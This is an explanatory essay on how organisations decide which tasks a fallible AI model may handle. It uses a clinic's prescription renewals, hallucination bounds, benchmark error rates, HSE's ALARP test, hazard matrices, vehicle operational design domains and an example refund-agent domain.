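# Choosing Which Tasks a Fallible AI Model Should Be Trusted With

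## What is scoping, and why are model errors not simply removed?

A medical clinic that receives several hundred prescription renewal requests a week might want an AI model to handle them. Most requests are routine, such as one from a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years and needs another three months' supply. A few renewals could do harm, for instance because the patient is now pregnant or has started a second drug that reacts badly with the first. The model will handle some requests wrongly, and nobody can tell beforehand which, so the clinic has to decide what the model may do alone. It might let the model renew blood-pressure tablets but not opioids, restrict it to adults with complete records, and require it to pass anything doubtful to a pharmacist.

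Scoping means choosing which kinds of task a model may handle, under which conditions, and which individual cases it should leave to someone else. The kinds of task are usually set out in an allowlist (also called a whitelist), a list of permitted tasks or actions with everything else refused. Each entry is a task class, a group of tasks similar enough for the clinic to test, permit or forbid together. Renewing blood-pressure prescriptions and renewing opioid prescriptions are separate task classes. The conditions go into an operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving for the written statement of the conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work properly. Conditions matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it now handles, which is why a good record with adults is weak evidence of how well a model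 will handle children's cases.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or act on an individual case, and defers when it also passes the case to a person or another system. A common way to decide when to abstain is selective prediction, in which the model gives each case a confidence score and answers only the cases that score high enough. The score is meant to rank cases by how likely the model is to be right. Suppose the model answers 800 of 1,000 renewal requests and defers 200. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, is 80%. If 16 of the 800 answers are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 2%. A pharmacist who reviews the renewals may catch some of the 16 errors before a patient takes the medication. The clinic has most reason to care about the residual harm, which is the harm expected from errors that nobody catches in time.

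Employers who try out a model often ask more bluntly whether it can do the job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked this about its own work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its staff. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities. A result like this is a good reason not to give a model the whole job, but it does not show which parts a model could do.

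Scoping would be unnecessary if developers could remove all of a model's errors. They have removed many, but there is a mathematical account of why some are so hard to remove.

### Why training produces errors

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model for use, often aiming to make it state fewer falsehoods. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that we should expect pretraining alone to produce hallucinations, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

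Their proof compares two jobs. One is to produce valid statements. The other is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. The first is at least as hard as the second, because anyone who reliably produces only valid statements has in effect already judged each candidate. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take the set of all plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. They then imagine a test pile. Half of it comes from the training text, and so is valid, and half consists of errors drawn at random, each as likely as any other. A base model can sort this pile with no further training, since it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise to reject it. If m is the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly,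 and err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The model's error rate is at least twice its sorting error, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, is the gap between the model's probability for the statements it accepts and their probability in the training text.

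The inequality follows from the two ways the sorting rule can fail. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will produce it at least that often. The rule can also reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up a tenth of the training text, the model must put about a tenth of its own probability, within δ, on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that tenth, because each has a probability no higher than 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the pile.

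For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is about half a percentage point. If the model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly and δ is one point, at least 18% of what it generates will be false.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model with a large δ could improve its training score by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down, so ordinary training should reduce δ. δ is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained version was less so.

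The clearest case where sorting must go badly is facts with no pattern behind them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates this with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled pictures, but no algorithm can learn a pet's birthday from its picture. Spelling has patterns that can be learned, and large models have mostly stopped making spelling mistakes. A private person's date of birth follows no pattern, so a model can only guess the date unless it appeared in the training text.

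*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already found a lower bound on the error rate for facts of this sort, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. It rests on Alan Turing's idea that, when sampling from a large collection, the share of items seen only once so far estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthday is not in the training text at all. A base model imitates text in which writers mostly state birthdays and seldom say that they don't know them, so it states a birthday for these people too,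 with one chance in 365 of being right.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate, one of which shrinks as the training text grows. With 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% minus δ. With only a thousand statements, the correction is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can achieve an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so the guaranteed minimum is not far below what is achievable.

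Other errors have different causes, and better engineering can fix some of them. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the first model's failure to a poor fit between model and task. They also list false statements copied from the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a secure cipher. Better data helps with the copied statements, but a model can avoid errors on the unsolvable problems only by declining to answer.

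### What "unavoidable" means

The lower bound concerns base models, which fit the text they learn from, and does not show that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a question-and-answer database and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates. It would answer the questions in the database, do well-formed sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality still holds for such a system, because it no longer resembles the text that people write and so has a very large δ. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

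Most language models give every possible string some probability above zero, as Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023, so every false statement has some chance of appearing. Errors are strictly inevitable in this sense, but only their rate matters in practice. A clinic need not worry about an error with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing.

In principle, then, a system that can abstain can avoid false answers, but models still give them. Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on how developers measure progress. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose penalizing wrong answers. Their claim about incentives is plausible but less secure than the theorem, because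 the paper does not train a model under the two kinds of scoring and compare the results.

Abstaining also has drawbacks. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, but coverage fell from 99% to 48%, and more than half of its answers were still wrong (26 out of 48). Abstention works only as well as the model's ability to pick out the cases it will get wrong, and somebody still has to answer the questions it declines.

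Work on more abstract models of language suggests that the trade-off between range and error is fundamental. In one such model, an algorithm sees a stream of examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed if it must eventually stop making errors, but one can succeed if it may keep making them in a share of its attempts that shrinks towards zero. These results concern idealised learners with unlimited time and don't give an error rate for any product. Like the example of the database with its calculator, though, they suggest that a guarantee of no errors is easiest to achieve for a system that attempts very little.

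### How often strong models err in late 2026

Models have become considerably better at factual recall in a year. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced its benchmark of hard factual questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026, the firm released a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this harder set, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. That score and its other published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest.

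Which of the two is better depends on the use. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers and more than four times as many false ones. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer it, but a clinic that cannot check answers would not. Based on the benchmark's first round of results, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises choosing a model for the demands of the particular use, rather than for its general performance, when knowledge matters.

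These questions were chosen to be difficult. Errors on easy questions are rarer but may be more awkward for scoping. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, contains 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each model tries each prompt several times. The five best models are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they are consistently right, across repeated tries and all four variants, on only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

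Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, so their figures overstate how often models fail simple questions in general. The models' inconsistency is harder to attribute to this selection, because each of the five best models could solve every family at least some of the time. A clinic that tried a request once and saw the right answer could therefore overestimate the model's reliability. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text and symbols. Two clinics could buy the same model and face quite different error rates if one receives renewal requests as typed forms and the other as photographs of pill bottles.

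## When is an error tolerable?

A clinic that has measured its model's error rate on its own requests still does not know whether that rate is acceptable. A wrong date in an appointment letter and a wrong opioid dose each count as one error. To compare task classes, the clinic needs to estimate the residual harm of each:

residual harm = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per uncaught error

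Suppose the model writes 1,000 appointment letters and makes an error in 2% of them. Receptionists catch 90% of the 20 errors, and each of the two that get through costs $100 in missed appointments and staff time, so the residual harm is $200. Suppose the model also handles 1,000 opioid renewals with an error rate of 0.5%. Nobody at the clinic reviews them, and the pharmacy catches only one of the five errors. If each of the four that reach patients does $50,000 of harm on average, the residual harm is $200,000, a thousand times that of the letters, even though the error rate is a quarter as high.

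The last term must be the average for uncaught errors, which can be higher than the average for all errors. A receptionist will spot a misspelt name more easily than a plausible but wrong date, and the wrong date is what makes a patient miss an appointment.

### What makes a task class more or less risky

In the formula, the harm per uncaught error depends on both severity and reversibility. A mistake that somebody can undo may waste little more than the time it takes to undo it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which draws on 547 GitHub issues about failures of AI coding assistants, reserves the top score on its five-point severity scale for immediate, irreversible harm. Its examples are deleting 3,000 lines of working code and wasting $2,400 on cloud computing. A company can make such a deletion less severe by keeping backups, and a clinic can limit the damage from a wrong opioid renewal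 by letting the model renew for seven days at a time instead of ninety.

The easier an AI's output is to check, the fewer errors get through. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) judges the consequences of a wrong AI-based decision by their severity, their probability and whether anyone could detect the error before it did harm. It also considers how much weight the AI's output carries next to other evidence. A sum is easy to check, but a summary of a 300-page medical record is hard to check without reading the record, which is the work the model was meant to save. A clinic that uses such summaries has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, because they may miss many of them.

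Volume matters because a model is cheap to run and can take on far more work than any one person. A pharmacist who makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 renewals may go a long time without making one, but a model with the same error rate that handles ten million renewals a year for a national chain would make about a thousand a year.

Those thousand errors may also be correlated. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that hardware parts fail at random, at measurable rates, while software failures are systematic and have a cause that only a design change can remove. Copies of a model likewise share their faults. If 100,000 patients have pharmacists who err independently, on one patient in 1,000, about 100 patients will get a wrong prescription, and the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If one model instead serves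 all of these patients and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that affects every one of them, the expected number of wrong prescriptions is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. The formula gives the same answer for both cases. One repair fixes a shared fault everywhere, but a reviewer that is another copy of the model may well miss the same errors.

The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. If the clinic replaces a pharmacist's review with a model, the clinic saves money and its patients run the extra risk. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a rule for such transfers in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance on hazardous installations. When a safety measure moves risk onto other people, HSE subtracts that added risk from the measure's benefits. HSE also assesses individual risk for the people at greatest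 risk, not for the average person.

### Tolerability regions and the ALARP test

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three criteria that regulators use to decide how much risk an employer may impose. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually as a limit that no benefit can justify exceeding. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls. HSE sees problems with applying any one of these everywhere. Equity-based limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and utility-based tests set no upper bound on risk. Technology-based rules could require a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

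HSE's framework combines all three by dividing risks into regions. In the unacceptable region, an activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is comparable to those that people ignore in daily life, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. The tolerable region lies between these two. There, people put up with a risk for the activity's benefits, provided that somebody has assessed the risk properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

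HSE suggests one in a million a year as the boundary between a broadly acceptable and a tolerable risk of death for an individual. The upper limit of tolerability is one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE calls these numbers guidelines and says the upper limits rarely apply in practice because most industries do much better. In construction, for instance, about one worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

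To apply these boundaries to the opioid renewals, suppose that one uncaught error in a hundred kills the patient. The $50,000 of harm per error would then correspond to valuing a life at $5 million. With four uncaught errors per 1,000 renewals, each renewal carries a 4 in 100,000 risk of death. A patient who renews monthly faces a risk of about one in 2,100 a year, well above HSE's limit for the public. If a pharmacist reviewed the renewals and caught 90% of the errors, the risk would fall to about one in 17,000 a year, inside the tolerable region. HSE did not design its limits for patients, who accept some risk from a drug in return for relief, but by those limits even an error rate of half a percent can be intolerable.

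In the tolerable region, the clinic would still have to ask whether it could reasonably do more. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of the risk weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's advice on cost-benefit analysis explains that this favours safety, because a measure can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

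If the pharmacist's review costs $10 per request, reviewing 1,000 opioid renewals costs $10,000 and cuts the residual harm from $200,000 to $25,000, so the clinic has to pay for it. Reviewing the appointment letters would also cost $10,000 but save at most $200, so the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes this test for complex models in safety-critical industries. Auditors would ask whether the owner had looked for sources of model error, matched verification to the consequences, and recorded why reducing the risk further would be disproportionate. One measure to consider is taking the task class away from the model, which costs the value of the work the model would have done.

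### The hazard matrix

Engineers often lack the figures for such calculations and sort hazards into broad bands instead. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, classifies each hazard by how severe an accident it could cause and how likely that accident is. Severity runs from catastrophic, which includes any death, to negligible. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, with a further level for eliminated hazards.

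*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) adapted this approach for Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. It added harms that weapons engineers had not needed to consider, such as discrimination and "consequential error", where the model leads people into misjudgments that damage someone's life. Such an error is critical if it affects many individuals, major if it affects a few, and minor if it does no long-term harm. The table combines the paper's decision for each cell with the example probability bands from *MIL-STD-882E*.

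| Probability of the harm | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | Stop | Stop | Stop | Accept after review |
| B. Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| C. Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| D. Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept |
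| E. Improbable: under 1 in a million | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept |

An error in an appointment letter does minor harm. Two letters in 1,000 go out with an uncaught error, so these letters belong in cell 4C and the clinic can accept the risk. An error in an opioid renewal can kill, so its severity is catastrophic, but its probability of 4 in 100,000 is remote. Renewals therefore belong in cell 1D, where senior managers have to decide whether to accept the risk.

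These placements depend on what the clinic counts as one exposure. The probability of a death is 4 in 100,000 per renewal, but over a year with 1,000 renewals it is about 4%, which moves renewals to 1B and changes the decision to "stop". The letters move to 4A, where the clinic can still accept them after a review. *MIL-STD-882E* leaves the unit open (it mentions flight hours, miles driven and years of service, among others), so a clinic that wanted a lenient answer could choose the smallest one. The standard requires each programme to document its numerical definitions of probability.

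The "remote" band also covers a thousandfold range of probability, so hazards with very different probabilities can fall in the same cell. The limits of the bands differ between documents too. An example in Khlaaf's 2023 paper extends "occasional" up to one in ten, while the military standard stops at one in a hundred. A critical harm with a probability of 2% would therefore be rated 2B under the military standard but 2C in the example, and the decision would change from "stop" to "senior managers decide" although the model was no safer. Severity ratings also vary. The $2,400 cloud bill that received the top score in the study of coding assistants would be negligible under the military standard, which puts all losses below $100,000 in its lowest category.

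For AI, the probability of a harm is harder to estimate than its severity. Khlaaf and colleagues used broad qualitative levels because data for a new kind of model were scarce. In 2023, Khlaaf still called the problem open because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Some of the ratings for Codex also depended on its limited abilities. Khlaaf and colleagues rated its use to build a weapons system as catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. They warned that this risk might grow as the model advanced, so such a rating holds only until a more capable model arrives.

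*MIL-STD-882E* also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Eliminating the hazard through design comes first, and training, warnings and protective equipment can never qualify a hazard for the "eliminated" level. By this logic, telling a model to be careful with opioids at best lowers the probability of a wrong renewal, while leaving opioids off the allowlist removes the hazard of the model wrongly renewing them, provided the clinic enforces the list. A person still has to renew those prescriptions, and people make mistakes too.

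### Which humans should the model match?

Whether the model's errors are tolerable depends on how it compares with the alternative. A pharmacist who made as many uncaught errors as the model would fall in the same cell, but nobody would conclude that clinics should stop renewing opioids. Suppose that 1,000 requests lead to 5 harmful outcomes if the model handles them, 10 if an average clinician does, 2 if the best clinician does, and 50 if nobody does and the patients run out of medication.

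The argument for comparing the model with the average clinician is that patients can expect no better from the present system. Moving 1,000 requests from average clinicians to the model prevents five harmful outcomes, which would still occur if a clinic waited for a better model. But some patients can be worse off even when the average improves. A patient whose requests used to go to the best clinician is now two and a half times as likely to be harmed.

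One argument for requiring the model to match the best clinician is that professions train their members to follow good practice, not average practice. A single model may also replace clinicians of every quality, which would justify spending more to improve it than anyone would spend on one employee. This standard is close to HSE's technology-based criterion, and the objection about furniture makers applies to it too. If the best clinicians have no time, rejecting a model that falls short of them leaves the requests to average clinicians or to nobody.

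For patients who would otherwise get no care, the bar is much lower. Even a model that led to 20 harmful outcomes, twice as many as an average clinician, would spare them 30 of the 50 they would have without care. But the model may become a permanent stopgap, because having it weakens the case for hiring a clinician. Patients who could have seen a clinician may also start using it, and for them the model should be compared with a clinician.

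The best way to judge whether a model's errors are tolerable in a particular case is to consider what would happen if the model declined. This can vary between clinics and even by time of day. A model might be fit to renew blood-pressure tablets on a Sunday night, when the alternative is a missed dose, but not on Monday morning, when a pharmacist is available. The best clinician's record is still useful evidence of what is achievable, which bears on the ALARP test of whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

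AI developers have not agreed on a baseline either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators use a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single step looks alarming.

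A fixed limit would prevent this drift, and some industries have one. US aviation guidance says that failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has gone through the public process needed to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and argues that engineers and companies should not set them alone. Companies' own limits can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

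### Rare disasters and unfair shares

Residual harm is an expected value, and critics of expected values object that a good average can hide a small chance of disaster or a heavy burden on a few people. HSE accepts much of this criticism and holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

The problem is worst when the possible harm has no obvious limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would appear to be infinite, and multiplying it by a probability would no longer help. The paper suggests that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty, but it can do so only in part. No precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the principle would require every conceivable precaution, including never deploying the model.

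A cap on the worst case is more practical. For major industrial sites, HSE proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 years. This cap is deliberately stricter than the average number of deaths would justify. An accident that killed exactly 50 people at that frequency would cause an average of one death a century. A hundred workers who each faced HSE's upper limit for risk of death, one in 1,000 a year, would suffer an average of one death a decade, and HSE could still regard that as just tolerable. A pharmacy chain could similarly limit how many renewals a model may issue before a person inspects a sample, so that a shared fault reaches hundreds of patients rather than 100,000. Such a cap lowers the expected harm only a little if the fault is rare, and it takes staff time every day.

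Separate limits on the error rate for each group help prevent errors from falling unfairly on some groups. Suppose the clinic's model makes errors on 1% of 900 requests in English and on 11% of 100 requests in other languages. That is 20 errors in 1,000 requests, the same 2% overall rate as for the appointment letters. Under a rule that no group may face an error rate above 3%, the model could handle the English requests but not the others. Khlaaf and colleagues made a similar judgment about Codex when they rated biased code as a critical hazard and noted that the distribution of harm was a critical consideration alongside severity and probability. HSE also applies different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes proposed near chemical plants, because the people there are more vulnerable.

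A group limit can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If nobody at the clinic can read the other 100 requests, those patients may wait weeks for a renewal, and they might have been better off with the model's 11% error rate. The clinic can justify the limit only if it also arranges for someone to handle those requests.

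## How are the conditions of safe use written down?

An error rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, so the clinic needs to write those conditions down as an operational design domain (ODD), precisely enough that staff or software can decide whether a new request falls within them. Engineers of automated vehicles have long written ODDs.

### Domains for automated vehicles

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular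 military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on specified roads.

This definition leaves open how to describe the conditions. *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), supplies a common vocabulary with three main groups of attributes. Scenery elements are fixed, like roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each group has many subdivisions, and the developer must give an objective measure for every attribute it uses. If a vehicle can cope only with light rain, the developer should write a limit of 2.5 mm an hour. Writing just "rainfall" would include downpours, because a broad attribute covers all its subdivisions.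 Limits can also depend on one another, so a developer might allow 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

The descriptions that companies publish for drivers are much looser. Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, in *ODD-diLLMma*, compared those of ten commercial driving systems from three companies. GMC's manual excluded "rain", while comma.ai, which makes openpilot, excluded "heavy rain". Tesla excluded "rain" for one of its systems and "heavy rain" for others. A reader cannot tell whether "rain" in one company's description means the same as "heavy rain" in another's.

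The descriptions also tend to list what is excluded, so anything the writer forgot counts as included. Hildebrandt and colleagues sorted 1,500 road images by openpilot's published conditions and found that a drive-thru lane and a hiking trail were technically inside the domain. They also had to agree on extra rules to sort the images consistently, partly because people interpreted "sharp curve" differently.

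### Leaving the domain

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so the developer also has to plan for the vehicle leaving its ODD. The vehicle compares the conditions around it with those written in the ODD, and should detect an approaching boundary early enough to act. It can then prompt a person to take over, switch to a mode with reduced performance, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

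At Level 3 of SAE's scale of driving automation, somebody must be ready to drive, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks that person to take over. At Level 4, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without help, for example by stopping in its lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to its depot. SAE treats this fallback as a separate function from driving, because a system that drives well within its domain may be unable to reach that condition on its own. A developer therefore has to design and test the fallback as well as the task.

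A brief departure from the domain does not always count as an exit. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 highway system needs clearly visible lane lines. It crosses a short stretch of faded lines by relying on its map or following the car in front, and prompts the driver to take over only when a longer stretch follows. This is sensible on the road, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a system was inside its domain when an accident happened.

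Staying inside the domain does not prevent errors either. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo had already recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June, also because of construction zones, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

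Waymo carried passengers on a road network that included freeways and junctions with police officers. SAE gives an example in which a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and is supposed to ask a remote assistant for a way around them. Someone could still argue that a closed lane lies outside any sensible domain, and that the cars had left theirs without noticing. On either view, a domain that includes freeways does not help a car that fails to recognise a closed lane.

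A narrower domain does help while engineers work on a repair. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times and that the company is keeping them off freeways until it has a final fix. California's motor vehicle department had barred the cars from the state's freeways a few days before the recalls.

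Openpilot's errors show a similar pattern. Hildebrandt and colleagues ran three versions of the system on the same images and treated a difference of more than 45 degrees in steering angle as a sign that at least one version had failed. They examined 250 such failures from each of two datasets that comma.ai published. In 31% of the first set and 26% of the second, the image met all of openpilot's published conditions.

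### Domains for general-purpose models

A driving system has one task, but a general-purpose language model can attempt almost anything that people put into words. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody can assess the safety of such a model without a stated domain, because it has too many possible applications and each brings its own risks. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue similarly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that an assessor can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function by studying the function and its surroundings, but would have to consider every function and every setting for a general-purpose model.

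Khlaaf proposes describing an AI system's domain in five categories:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as health, law or finance. A model that serves several fields needs a separate risk assessment for each.
- **Users:** everyone with a part in the system, including the people it makes judgments about, the workers who label its training data and the staff who supervise it.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
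- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, language, race and other traits on which people often suffer discrimination.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

Assessors consider combinations of the categories and ask what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's examples is a classifier for skin cancer. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard in this combination is that a model trained on too few images of darker skin will miss cancers in some patients.

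These categories are better suited to finding hazards than to setting operating limits. A clinic would use the race category to check whether its test cases included patients of every skin colour, but it would not make race an exit condition. The taxonomy also has no category for what the system should do when it leaves its domain.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose something closer to operating limits. A bank would write a profile for each AI agent it deploys, meaning each model that acts through software tools as well as producing text. In the profile, the bank would claim that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, within a stated ODD, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. A car's ODD is largely sufficient by itself because driving is a single task, but agents can do so many things that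 Hsu and colleagues treat permitted actions separately.

The ODD part of a profile covers the use case, the data, the scope of operation, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases, including dispute resolution, mortgage origination and tax-loss harvesting. There are many more possible ODDs than use cases, because the other conditions can vary for each use case. With only three customer groups and four jurisdictions, 52 use cases would give 624 combinations. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the industry can standardise the ODD template, but that institutions will have to write each ODD themselves.

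They also require the agent to recognise when a request, an observation, a resource or a situation lies outside its domain. It must then halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile specifies. For instance, an agent that writes market research should refuse to handle a margin call, which is a demand that an investor put up more money or collateral. If an agent carries on after leaving its domain, the bank's claim about it is false. In both of their example profiles, the claim expires after a month, or sooner if the bank makes a material change to the model or its tools. The framework is still a working draft, and its designers do not yet know whether two banks would describe the same agent in the same words.

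### An ODD for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. Its ODD might look like this.

| Part of the ODD | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Request types | Refunds for items that arrived broken, were not the item ordered, or never arrived, within 60 days of the order |
| Customers | People logged in to the account that placed the order |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
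| Amounts | Up to $100 per order, or $30 if no photograph or tracking record supports the claim; up to $200 per customer in any 90 days |
| Data available | Order, payment and tracking records; the customer's messages and photographs |
| Tools | Look up an order, payment or parcel; refund the original payment card; reply to the customer; pass the case to staff |
| Exit conditions | The request breaks any limit above; a record is missing or contradicts the customer; the customer reports an injury or a dangerous product, or threatens legal action |
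| On exit | Issue no refund; tell the customer that a person will reply within one working day; send staff the conversation and the reason for the exit |
| Validity | One month, or until the shop changes the model or the tools |

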